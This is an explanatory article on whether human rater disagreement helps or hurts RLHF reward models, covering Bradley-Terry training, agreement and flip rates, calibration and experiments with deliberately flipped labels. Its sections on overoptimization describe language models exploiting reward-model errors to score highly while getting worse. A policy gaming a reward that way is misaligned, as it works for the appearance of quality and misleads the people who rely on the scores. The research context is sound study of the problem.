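# Does rater noise help or hurt reward models trained on human preferences?

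## How reward models learn from comparisons, and what counts as noise

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single score for how good the response is. Developers train it on human comparisons so that responses people prefer score higher. Human raters can compare tens or hundreds of thousands of pairs of responses, but they can't judge every response that a language model produces over a whole training run, so the reward model scores them instead. Training a language model against these scores is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It is now one of several methods that developers combine to train a language model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a recipe for DeepSeek's R1 model that starts with large-scale training on problems with checkable answers and uses reward models trained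 on preferences at the final stage.

Raters often disagree with each other, and sometimes with their own earlier choices. Machine learning researchers usually call this noise and try to remove it. But noise may also do some good by keeping a reward model from becoming overconfident and therefore easy to exploit. Whether it does depends on how the model is trained and what kind of noise is in the data.

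### From one choice to one training example

A rater sees a prompt, such as a request to explain how vaccines work, and two responses, then picks one. The dataset stores the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response as one record. The record usually doesn't show whether the choice was easy or whether another rater would have made the same one.

To turn such records into scores, developers need an assumption about how quality produces choices. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the probability of preferring response A to response B a function of the difference between their rewards:

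$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The difference $r_A - r_B$ is the margin, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare the reward scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Only the gap matters, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction.

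Training then adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the logistic loss, $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, averaged over all records. Suppose the reward model gives the chosen response a reward of 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5. The margin is 1, the predicted probability of the rater's choice is σ(1) ≈ 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73 ≈ 0.31. If the rater had chosen the other response, the predicted probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31.

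At a margin of 4 the asymmetry is much larger. The loss is 0.02 for a label that agrees with the model and 4.02 for one that contradicts it, and the contradicting label pulls on the margin about 55 times as hard. Much of the dispute over rater noise stems from this arithmetic. If every label on a certain sort of pair agrees, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin minimizes it. If one label in ten on such pairs points the other way, the loss is lowest at a margin of log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2. Wrong labels therefore pull scores closer together, which helps if the gap between them was growing too large but hurts if it was right.

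The Bradley-Terry model predicts almost no mistakes when one option is far better, but real raters still make some. To account for this, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%.

### Using the score, and overusing it

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n: sample n responses from the language model and keep the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the language model itself, so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty as they do this, and maximize

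$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where π is the model in training and π_ref the model it started from. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the two have drifted apart in the responses they produce, and β sets the price of drifting. Best-of-n has a KL divergence too, log n − (n−1)/n, which comes to about 1.8 for n = 16 and about 5.9 for n = 1,000. So KL divergence serves as a rough gauge of how hard anyone has pushed on the reward model, though the same amount of it means different things for the two methods.

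A reward model only approximates what people want, so a search for the highest score will eventually find responses that score well because the approximation is wrong about them. Overoptimization begins when a higher score means a worse response. Measuring it with people would take an enormous number of new judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They treated its scores as the truth and used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels and optimized against these smaller models. The large model's score is called the gold reward, and the small model's score is called the proxy reward. Because the experimenter can check the gold reward of any response, they can see when the two scores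 diverge.

Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward under best-of-n follows d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy (this β is unrelated to the penalty above). The curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, while the proxy reward keeps rising. Larger proxies and more data gave better gold rewards. The KL penalty worked like early stopping and didn't increase the gold reward at a given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

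The gold model always marked the higher-scoring response as preferred, so these labels contain no rater noise. A small network and a finite dataset are enough to cause overoptimization, even without noisy labels. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the design leaves out one source of trouble, the gap between what raters choose and what they actually want.

Those experiments used models of the GPT-3 generation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They found that the highest achievable gold reward grows very slowly with the number of comparisons M, as the square root of log M.

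### Calibration

A reward model can rank responses well and still be far too confident. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often they come true. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. To measure the shortfall they sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

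$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions, weighted by group size. Scientific publications still commonly report it, according to *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026). If 600 of 1,000 predictions have an average confidence of 0.9 but only 75% of them are right, and the other 400 have confidence that matches their accuracy, the error is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09.

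Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) point out in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* that if the chosen response always comes first in the record, every reward model prediction above 0.5 is correct by construction. They therefore enter each pair twice, once in each order, and check how often the first response really won. On one public dataset, they found a calibration error of 0.183 with the original labels and 0.086 after they reversed 30% of the training labels at random, while the models kept at least 93% of their accuracy. But a low calibration error doesn't by itself make a reward model useful, since a model that answered 0.5 to every pair would be perfectly calibrated without ever indicating which response was better.

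### Kinds of noise

The simplest kind of noise is the uniform flip, in which a rater means to click one response but clicks the other, and this is equally likely whatever the responses contain. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) defines it as reversing each label of a clean dataset with a fixed probability ε, the flip rate.

Under strength-dependent noise, raters make more mistakes when the two responses are closer in quality. Someone lifting two suitcases to judge which is heavier is close to guessing if they weigh nearly the same, but is almost never wrong if one is full and the other empty. In Im and Li's version, the better response wins with probability σ(margin/ω), where a larger ω means less reliable judgment. At ω = 1, raters choose the wrong response 45% of the time when the true margin is 0.2, and less than 2% of the time when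 it is 4. The Bradley-Terry formula already includes this noise, so a reward model trained with it is fitting the kind of data the formula describes. The wrong answers are also informative, because their frequency shows how close the two responses are.

The same rater can show both kinds of noise. The simulated rater in *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) first makes a choice with odds that depend on the margin, and that choice then has a fixed chance of being reversed.

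Noise is instance-dependent when the chance of error varies in any way with the content of the pair, so strength-dependent noise is a special case. For example, a rater who reads two short answers closely and skims two long ones makes more mistakes on the long ones. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives each pair its own flip rate ε_x, so that a response with a true chance p of winning is recorded as the winner with probability (1 − ε_x)p + ε_x(1 − p). With p = 0.9 and ε_x = 0.2, that probability is 0.74. The paper estimates ε_x from the length of the responses, how improbable the text is under a language model, and the margin. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) treats instance-dependent noise as typical of preference data, since ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement.

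Systematic error pushes judgments in a consistent direction. The best-known example in preference data is a liking for longer answers regardless of quality. Collecting more labels does not remove this kind of error, as it does with independent mistakes. If 101 raters each err independently 30% of the time, the chance that their majority is wrong is below one in ten thousand. If all 101 favor length, their majority will be wrong nearly every time the longer answer is worse. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make this argument in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* about raters under sustained stress, whose judgments might all shift the same way. That shift is still a hypothesis, but the statistical point holds for any shared bias.

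Honest disagreement doesn't fit any of these neatly. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined pairs on which raters had split and traced over 75% of the disagreements to matters such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt. For example, when a prompt asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, one response introduced itself as a robust, scalable database and the other displayed a command prompt. A flip rate assumes a true label that someone got wrong, but this pair has none. Near-equal quality doesn't explain many of the splits either, since raters on both sides often had a strong preference. Bradley-Terry gives a 60/40 split a margin of about 0.4 whether every rater slightly favored the same answer or two groups strongly favored different ones. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) distinguishes treating raters as noisy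 sensors of an objective truth from treating them as people whose disagreement may be legitimate.

### Help or hurt, compared with what?

Whether noise helps or hurts depends on which other labels the noisy ones are compared with, and people who argue about it often have different comparisons in mind.

The cleanest comparison keeps the pairs and replaces the labels with perfect ones. Aouad and colleagues did this with their gold model, training the same starting network on the same pairs in the same order, once with perfect labels and once with labels drawn from Bradley-Terry. The two sets of labels differed on 33.6% of the pairs because most of the responses were close in quality, not because of careless rating. This comparison isolates the effect of noise, but nobody can buy perfect labels. Perfect labels also lose information, because always naming the better response doesn't show how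 much better it was. Gao and colleagues had to rescale their proxies' scores afterwards for that reason.

A developer with a fixed budget must choose between many quick labels and fewer careful ones. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) puts the cost of an annotated pair at 10 to 70 cents, so 7,000 dollars buys between 10,000 and 70,000 pairs. Flipping labels at a uniform rate ε multiplies their average lean toward one response by 1 − 2ε, so detecting a slight lean takes roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels. At a flip rate of 25%, that is 4 times as many, and 70,000 cheap labels would be as useful as about 17,500 clean ones. That is still more than the 10,000 careful labels the same money would buy, even if those were perfect. The Skywork results, however, favor careful labeling. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a seed set brought almost no gain, while 290,000 curated pairs were enough for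 an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open model of 70 billion. This is not a pure test of noise, because curation changes which pairs are in the data as well as how accurate the labels are.

Reward models can be trained on each rater's vote or on the majority verdict. Majority voting removes raters' slips, but also any sign that a pair was contested. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models both ways. On pairs where raters agreed, the models gave the winner an average probability of 0.79 after training on majority labels and 0.67 after training on individual votes. Individual votes made the models less confident, but neither version reliably distinguished contested pairs from agreed ones. Later work traced part of the problem to using a single yes-or-no verdict. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) shows that even a model that always picks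 the majority's choice misses a 60/40 vote by 0.4, while a mixture of eight weak reward models can match the vote shares more closely.

There are three views on noise in these comparisons. The first is that noise is harmful because wrong labels teach a reward model wrong preferences, so the fewer the better. The second is that noise regularizes the model and adds information, because contradictory labels limit the margins between reward scores and show which comparisons were close. The third is that the pattern of errors matters more than their number, so a few errors in the same direction can do more harm than many random ones.

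## How often human raters disagree, and why

Two people comparing the same pair of AI outputs usually choose the same one between 60% and 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Researchers often start from such figures when they estimate how noisy preference data is. But the figures don't all measure the same thing, and converting them into a share of wrong labels requires several assumptions.

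### Who agreed with whom

The lowest of the well-known agreement rates is 63%, for HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations that Anthropic collected to train an early assistant. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) compared crowdworkers' choices with those of Anthropic researchers, so the figure doesn't show how often crowdworkers agree with each other. It is based on about 320 examples, which Bai and colleagues suspect were a poor sample because their reward model was also several points less accurate on them. The researchers had picked workers for the quality of their writing, not for agreement, and mostly let them decide what "helpful" meant.

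Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found that the hired labelers who produced the training data for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group from the same vendors, who hadn't taken OpenAI's screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. The test selected people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful outputs, which doesn't necessarily make them agree more.

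In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), labelers and researchers compared summaries of Reddit posts. Labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time, and the researchers, who had written the labelers' instructions, agreed with each other 73% of the time. On one subset, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time. The difficulty of the pair affected agreement more than who was rating it. Researchers agreed about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same model, and about 80% when one came from a weaker model and the other from a person.

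Filtering can make agreement look much higher. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89 for a dataset from Nvidia. Kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, and the weighted version penalizes large disagreements more. They collected three to five judgments per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and discarded the pair if even those were far apart. Zhang and colleagues calculated the same statistic without discarding contested pairs and got 0.39 for the earlier HelpSteer2 and 0.27 for MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs. Each MultiPref pair has four judgments, two from crowdworkers and two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field, according to *ResponseRank* (2025).

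A commonly cited range for noise is 20–40%, from *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024). Most of the rates in that paper's table compare AI judges or reward models with human labels. Only one entry concerns human raters, 19–37% on a set of chatbot questions called MT-Bench. It comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng and colleagues, 2023), a study with 58 labelers, mostly graduate students. Two labelers agreed 81% of the time if ties are left out and 63% if ties count as a third answer, so they disagreed 19% or 37% of the time. When two people disagree about a two-way choice, at most one of them is wrong, so the share of wrong labels should be lower than the rate of disagreement.

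### From agreement to flip rate

To work out how much lower, suppose that every pair has a better response and that two raters each miss it with probability ε, independently of each other. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate a is

$$a = (1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{1-\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

| Comparison | Agreement | Implied flip rate |
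|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, researchers with crowdworkers | 63% | 25% |
| Summaries, labelers with each other | 72% | 17% |
| InstructGPT, training labelers with each other | 73% | 16% |
| InstructGPT, unscreened labelers with each other | 77% | 13% |
| MT-Bench, labelers with each other, without ties | 81% | 11% |

The quantity 2a − 1 is also the unweighted kappa when chance agreement is 50%. It equals (1 − 2ε)², so one clean label is worth 1/(2a − 1) noisy ones, or about 2.2 at 73% agreement and 3.8 at 63%.

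Stiennon and colleagues provide a rough check on the formula. If labelers and researchers all err 17% of the time, a majority of three labelers errs about 7.5% of the time and should agree with a researcher 78% of the time, up from 72% for a single labeler. The measured agreement for the majority was 77%. If raters had instead been certain about some pairs and guessing on the rest, a majority vote would have left agreement at 72%. The result supports the formula, but it doesn't show that the minority was mistaken, because agreement would rise by the same amount if 17% of people had a different taste on each pair.

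The formula also assumes that both raters are equally reliable. If their flip rates, ε₁ and ε₂, differ, it becomes (1 − 2ε₁)(1 − 2ε₂) = 2a − 1. For HH-RLHF, a flip rate of 25% is right only if Anthropic's researchers erred as often as the crowdworkers. If the researchers erred 10% of the time, the crowdworkers' flip rate was 34%, and if the researchers never erred, it was 37%.

When some pairs are harder to judge than others, the formula that converts agreement rates into flip rates gives too low a figure. Suppose raters always get 46% of pairs right and guess on the other 54%. They agree 73% of the time. The formula converts that to a 16% flip rate, but they actually pick the worse response 27% of the time. Noise that depends on how much better one response is follows roughly this pattern.

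Shared errors have the same effect, because two raters who make the same mistake agree. The shared stress that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize could arise, for example, if the same workers rotate between labeling disturbing content and ranking responses. AI annotators show more plainly that raters can agree without being accurate. In *TaP* (2025), language models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, and people about 80%. That could mean the models were more accurate, or that they had the same biases.

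Finally, the formula works only if each comparison has a right answer. In MultiPref, 26% of the judgments are ties. Without a tie option, those raters would have to pick a response, and their picks would lower the agreement rate even though neither choice was a mistake.

### Asking the same rater twice

Two raters may disagree because one made a mistake or because their tastes differ, and agreement rates between raters can't distinguish these causes. Asking the same rater the same question in a later session partly can, since a stable taste should produce the same answer and a mistake usually won't recur.

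*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a test of whether people repeat their own judgments. Participants compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, one written with access to stored memories about them and one without. Ten of them returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They favored the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called it much better and 59% when they had called it only slightly better. They were judging answers to their own questions, so nobody else was better placed to know what they wanted. But the sample is small, and the 15-point gap between strong and slight preferences has a standard error of about 11 points. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the changes may have been to a tie rather than to the other response.

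Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for inconsistent ratings in two larger datasets with scores from 0 to 100. People rated chatbot responses in PRISM and the harmfulness of prompts in PluriHarms. The researchers compared each person's ratings of very similar items and counted two ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent. The median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs, much higher than the pooled 20%, which gives more weight to people with many pairs. One person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a routine offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't screen for it in advance.

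Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The PluriHarms sample contains only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of them differ in harmfulness, so a rater who scored those prompts differently may have been right. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. They also classified 44 repeats of identical exchanges in PRISM, selected because the scores differed, and attributed 57% of them to "non-attitudes", answers from people who have no real opinion. Because of that selection, the 57% doesn't apply to ratings in general.

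A rater's scores can also change without reversing a preference. Someone who gives two responses 80 and 60 one day and 60 and 40 the next has scored both inconsistently but still prefers the same one. These results therefore don't show how often raters would reverse their preference when comparing two responses, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably do have stable preferences where one response is clearly better.

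The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores 13 points lower on average, and removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This has been taken as evidence that the inconsistency isn't symmetric noise. A ceiling effect might explain part of it, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters notice when their choice is switched. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the response they had rejected, labeled as their choice, and asked them to justify choosing it. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and earlier experiments had found it with photographs of faces and with moral opinions.

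The 91% is the share of swaps that participants missed, not a flip rate, because each swap came after the participant had chosen, and ordinary annotation has no such step. The page also displayed only one response, while professional tools often keep both in view. Many participants who missed the swap hadn't adopted the new choice either. In 69 of the 200 cases their explanation described the response they had originally picked, in 42 it described the swapped one, and in 71 it was too vague to trace. The experiment does show that asking raters to justify their labels is a poor way to catch corrupted ones.

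In the same experiment, participants' choices matched the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, which implies a flip rate of about 33% if they and the original crowdworkers were equally reliable. Wu puts the existing noise in HH-RLHF at 10–15%, based on the 63% agreement, but that is too low because, under the formula above, two raters who each erred 15% of the time would agree almost 75% of the time.

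### What the disagreements are about

The table below shows the main causes that Zhang and colleagues found for split votes. A pair could have several causes, so the shares overlap.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
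| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Errors account for a minority of disagreements, and the rater isn't always at fault in those cases, because the category covers responses with a mistake that some raters missed and others noticed but didn't think important.

These shares cover only some of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues left out pairs on which all the raters had slight preferences or none, where raters should most often be close to guessing. The remaining pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. The causes are also the researchers' own interpretation. When three of them independently labeled 50 more pairs from each dataset, they agreed only moderately, with a kappa of about 0.6.

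Some disagreement comes from the way developers ask the question. Raters who give a single overall verdict have to weigh helpfulness against safety, and they don't all do it the same way. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 62% of the time on a combined judgment, but 69% on helpfulness and 67% on safety when they judged each separately. By the formula, the flip rate falls from 26% to around 20%, although the raters may have been no more careful. The company that manages the raters may matter too. Wang and colleagues noticed that one vendor's annotators mostly gave firm verdicts while another's tended to hedge. They suspect that the first vendor had trained its annotators to be decisive, though the prompts also differed.

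### Mistakes or values

If most splits come from taste, context or priorities, it is a mistake to call the minority's labels wrong. The case for this is strongest where even experts disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses to mental health prompts. Reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, on a scale where 1 means that raters fully agree and values near 0 mean that the ratings depend mostly on who gave them. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, each described a coherent approach to treatment, such as putting safety first or keeping the patient engaged. But part of the disagreement arose because some psychiatrists scored consistently lower than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. A constant difference like that would disappear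 if they compared two responses instead of rating each one.

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, argue that many questions have more than one valid answer. For example, a person asked when Malaysia became independent could reasonably say 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. They had 20 Malaysian participants mark responses as acceptable or not, with three people judging three responses to each of 107 prompts. On 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted at least two of the responses. But participants accepted 65% of all responses, and accepting at random at that rate would give the same result on about 80% of prompts, so their written reasons are better evidence for the argument than the 79% figure. Someone who accepts two answers may also still prefer one of them.

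In the summarization project, however, agreement among the researchers rose from 65–80% to about 95% when they discussed their comparisons. People with settled differences in values wouldn't normally converge so easily, so many of the original disagreements probably arose because one person had overlooked something. But discussion also creates pressure to conform, and summaries of Reddit posts leave less room for conflicting values than advice about self-harm does.

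Even when disagreement is legitimate, a developer who trains one model on one reward has to choose how to handle it. Counting every vote, taking the majority and dropping contested pairs produce different scores, and optimization magnifies any gap between the scores of two responses. Under the KL-penalized objective, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/β). If 60% of raters prefer A to B, the Bradley-Terry margin is log 1.5, and a model that was equally likely to produce either will produce A 60% of the time at β = 1. At β = 0.1, it will produce A about 58 times as often as B, so the 40% who prefer B will almost never get it.

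Ghafouri and colleagues would discard or downweight answers that reflect no opinion, reword questions that confuse people, and preserve stable disagreements. They argue that a richer statistical model of noise could not replace this sorting, because it would still fail to distinguish an answer that contains no information from one that depends on how the question was framed. Sorting the answers requires repeated questions, which most preference datasets don't include, and they leave open whether it would produce better reward models.

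## The case that rater noise mainly damages reward models

Many researchers who work on preference data treat a wrong label as purely harmful. In their view, correct labels are needed to offset it, it shifts the reward model's scores, and the language model trained on those scores learns the mistake. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* argues that reward models memorize noise and that optimization "does not suppress but rather amplifies these errors", because the language model exploits the reward model's blind spots.

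*Skywork-Reward-V2* similarly suggests that open reward models perform poorly mainly because their training data is narrow, machine-labeled or loosely checked. Among several versions of the earlier 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, every one with a modified loss scored lower on average than the original. The paper focuses on the data instead, keeping 26 million of 40 million pairs. The smallest new model, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 70.9 on seven benchmarks, against 71.2 for the old 27-billion-parameter model. It also had a newer base model and far more training pairs, so cleaner labels probably explain only part of the gain.

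### What flips cost in data

Suppose raters compare responses A and B many times, and each choice counts as +1 for A or −1 for B. If A wins with probability p, the average label is m = 2p − 1. Now reverse each label with probability ε. A label of +1 stays +1 with probability 1 − ε and becomes −1 with probability ε, so on average it is worth only 1 − 2ε, and the average of all the labels shrinks to (1 − 2ε)m. Their variance doesn't shrink:

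$$\mathrm{Var} = 1 - (1-2\varepsilon)^2 m^2$$

For a close pair, m is near zero and the variance is near 1 with or without flips. The average of n labels then has a standard error of about 1/√n, and the ratio of signal to noise is

$$\frac{(1-2\varepsilon)\,m}{1/\sqrt{n}} = m\sqrt{n(1-2\varepsilon)^2}$$

If labels are flipped at random with probability ε, n noisy labels are worth about n(1 − 2ε)² clean ones. Suppose clean labels would favor response A over response B 55% of the time. Detecting that preference at two standard errors takes 400 clean labels. At a flip rate of 25%, A wins only 52.5% of the time, and detection takes 1,600 labels. At 35%, A wins 51.5% of the time, and detection takes about 4,400 labels, eleven times as many as with clean labels.

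| Flip rate | Noisy labels needed to replace one clean label |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 |
| 20% | 2.8 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 30% | 6.3 |
| 35% | 11 |
| 40% | 25 |
| 45% | 100 |

The flip rates of 11% to 25% implied by rater agreement correspond to multipliers between 1.6 and 4.

Noise raises the number of labels needed by more if the aim is to learn how much better A is. When A wins 95% of clean comparisons, measuring the margin to a given precision takes about 17 times as many labels with a 25% flip rate as with no flips, even if the developer knows the rate. Clean labels on such a pair almost all agree, so flips cause most of the variation. Learning only which response is better still takes a handful of labels.

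A reward model rarely sees the same pair 400 times, but it pools what it learns from similar pairs, and the same factor appears in the theory of how it does so. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, studied direct preference optimization, or DPO, which trains a language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Using a loss corrected for a known flip rate, and a simple model with d parameters, they proved that the trained model's reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount of order

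$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

To keep this shortfall constant as ε rises, n must grow as 1/(1 − 2ε)². The proof assumes that the original model's responses cover the relevant features well, but the correction also applies to ordinary reward models.

An upper bound leaves open whether a cleverer method could avoid the cost. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, had already ruled this out for linear reward models. They considered raters whose answers a device reverses at random to protect their privacy, which has the same effect as a uniform flip. In terms of the flip rate, they showed that no method can bring the squared error below the order of

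$$\frac{d}{n}\left(1 + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}\right)$$

As ε approaches one half, this grows at the same rate as the square of the upper bound. Both results omit constants, so they confirm how the amount of data needed grows with noise, but not that 25% noise requires exactly four times as much.

### How flips distort the scores

More labels reduce random error, but with the ordinary loss they don't remove the bias. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 0, 1 and 4, and a quarter of the labels on every pair point the wrong way. Even with unlimited data, the model sees the following:

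| True margin | How often the better response wins in the data | Margin that fits this frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 0.47 |
| 3 | 73% | 0.98 |
| 4 | 74% | 1.05 |

The true margins add up (1 + 3 = 4), but the fitted ones can't, because 0.47 + 0.98 is 1.45 and no fitted margin can exceed log 3, or about 1.1. No set of three scores can therefore match all the frequencies, so the reward model can fit them only approximately, and the scores it learns depend on which pairs are most common in the data. Large gaps shrink much more than small ones, so the reward model understates how much better an excellent response is than a good one.

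### From the labels to the trained model

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan also tested how much the damage carries over to a language model, using GPT-2, which was already old at the time. The model had to continue the first 20 tokens of a movie review in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier served as the gold reward. They built 10,000 training pairs, leaving out any in which the two continuations scored almost the same. The reviews scored 0.99 on average when they optimized against a reward model trained on clean labels, and 0.78 when they reversed 40% of the labels before training the reward model.

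The scores had a standard deviation of 0.41, about what one would expect if 78% of the reviews scored 1 and the rest 0. So the noise probably made about one in five reviews clearly negative, rather than making every review slightly less positive. By the formula above, 10,000 labels at a 40% flip rate are only as informative as about 400 clean ones, so one might have expected a worse result.

Gao, Alon and Metzler ran a broader experiment in 2024, also on models that are now old. They trained an 11-billion-parameter model on human comparisons of Reddit summaries and assistant responses, and treated its scores as the gold reward. A 770-million-parameter model wrote eight responses to each prompt, and they paired these responses at random. The gold model labeled the pairs, and they corrupted the labels with uniform flips, with noise that depended on the strength of the preference, or by adding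 random errors to the gold scores before comparing them. They then trained the smaller model on these labels with DPO and measured its win rate, the share of prompts on which the gold model scored the trained model's response above one from the same model before DPO.

When less than 30% of the labels were wrong, 10 more points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The study's abstract highlights the 30-point figure, and Xu and colleagues repeat it without the noise range, but it applies to labels that are already close to random. The effective sample size predicts this pattern. As noise rises from 20% to 30%, the value of a label falls from 36% of a clean one to 16%, and as noise rises from 40% to 50%, it falls from 4% to nothing. Even at 45% noise, the trained model beat the untrained one more than half the time.

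The different kinds of noise did similar harm when they occurred at the same rate, which supports the view that the harm depends on the number of errors rather than their kind. A stronger KL penalty and more dropout, a standard defense against overfitting, generally didn't help and sometimes made things worse. Discarding pairs that the gold model scored as close helped against strength-dependent noise and errors in the scores, even when it removed more than half of the data. In practice, though, developers have no gold model to identify those pairs.

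Later results on larger models are consistent with the milder part of this range. Xu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with DPO after flipping some of the labels based on each pair's content. Raising the share of flipped labels from 20% to 40% lowered the win rate from 62.9% to 56.1% for Llama and from 45.8% to 35.4% for Mistral.

### Why hard comparisons suffer most

The same flip rate can be almost harmless on one dataset and harmful on another. Im and Li explain this using the vectors that represent inputs inside a language model. In Llama-3.1-8B these vectors all have nearly the same length, so they can be treated as points on a sphere. Im and Li assume that the points form two clusters, one for inputs where the first of two answers is better and one for inputs where the second is. Training places a boundary between the clusters. Flipped labels weaken the tendency of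 training to move the boundary toward the right position, but with enough examples it still moves in the right direction.

Their theorem covers N labels with a flip rate of up to

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{1}{2} - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

where γ measures how tightly the clusters are packed. Below this threshold, and if the clusters lie far enough apart, the share of new comparisons that the model gets wrong is at most a constant times exp(−dγ²/(5(2 + γ))), where d is the dimension of the vectors. For the Llama model d is 4,096, so the exponent is about −82 at γ = 0.5 but only −1 at γ = 0.05. In the first case errors all but disappear despite the noise, and in the second the theorem guarantees almost nothing.

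With loose or overlapping clusters, the number of labels needed to stay accurate grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), ignoring logarithmic terms. The effects of difficulty and noise therefore multiply. Halving γ quadruples the number of labels, and raising the flip rate ε from zero to 25% quadruples it again. Strength-dependent noise has the same effect, apart from a small correction. The theory covers only early training, before the loss has fallen far, so it doesn't address memorization.

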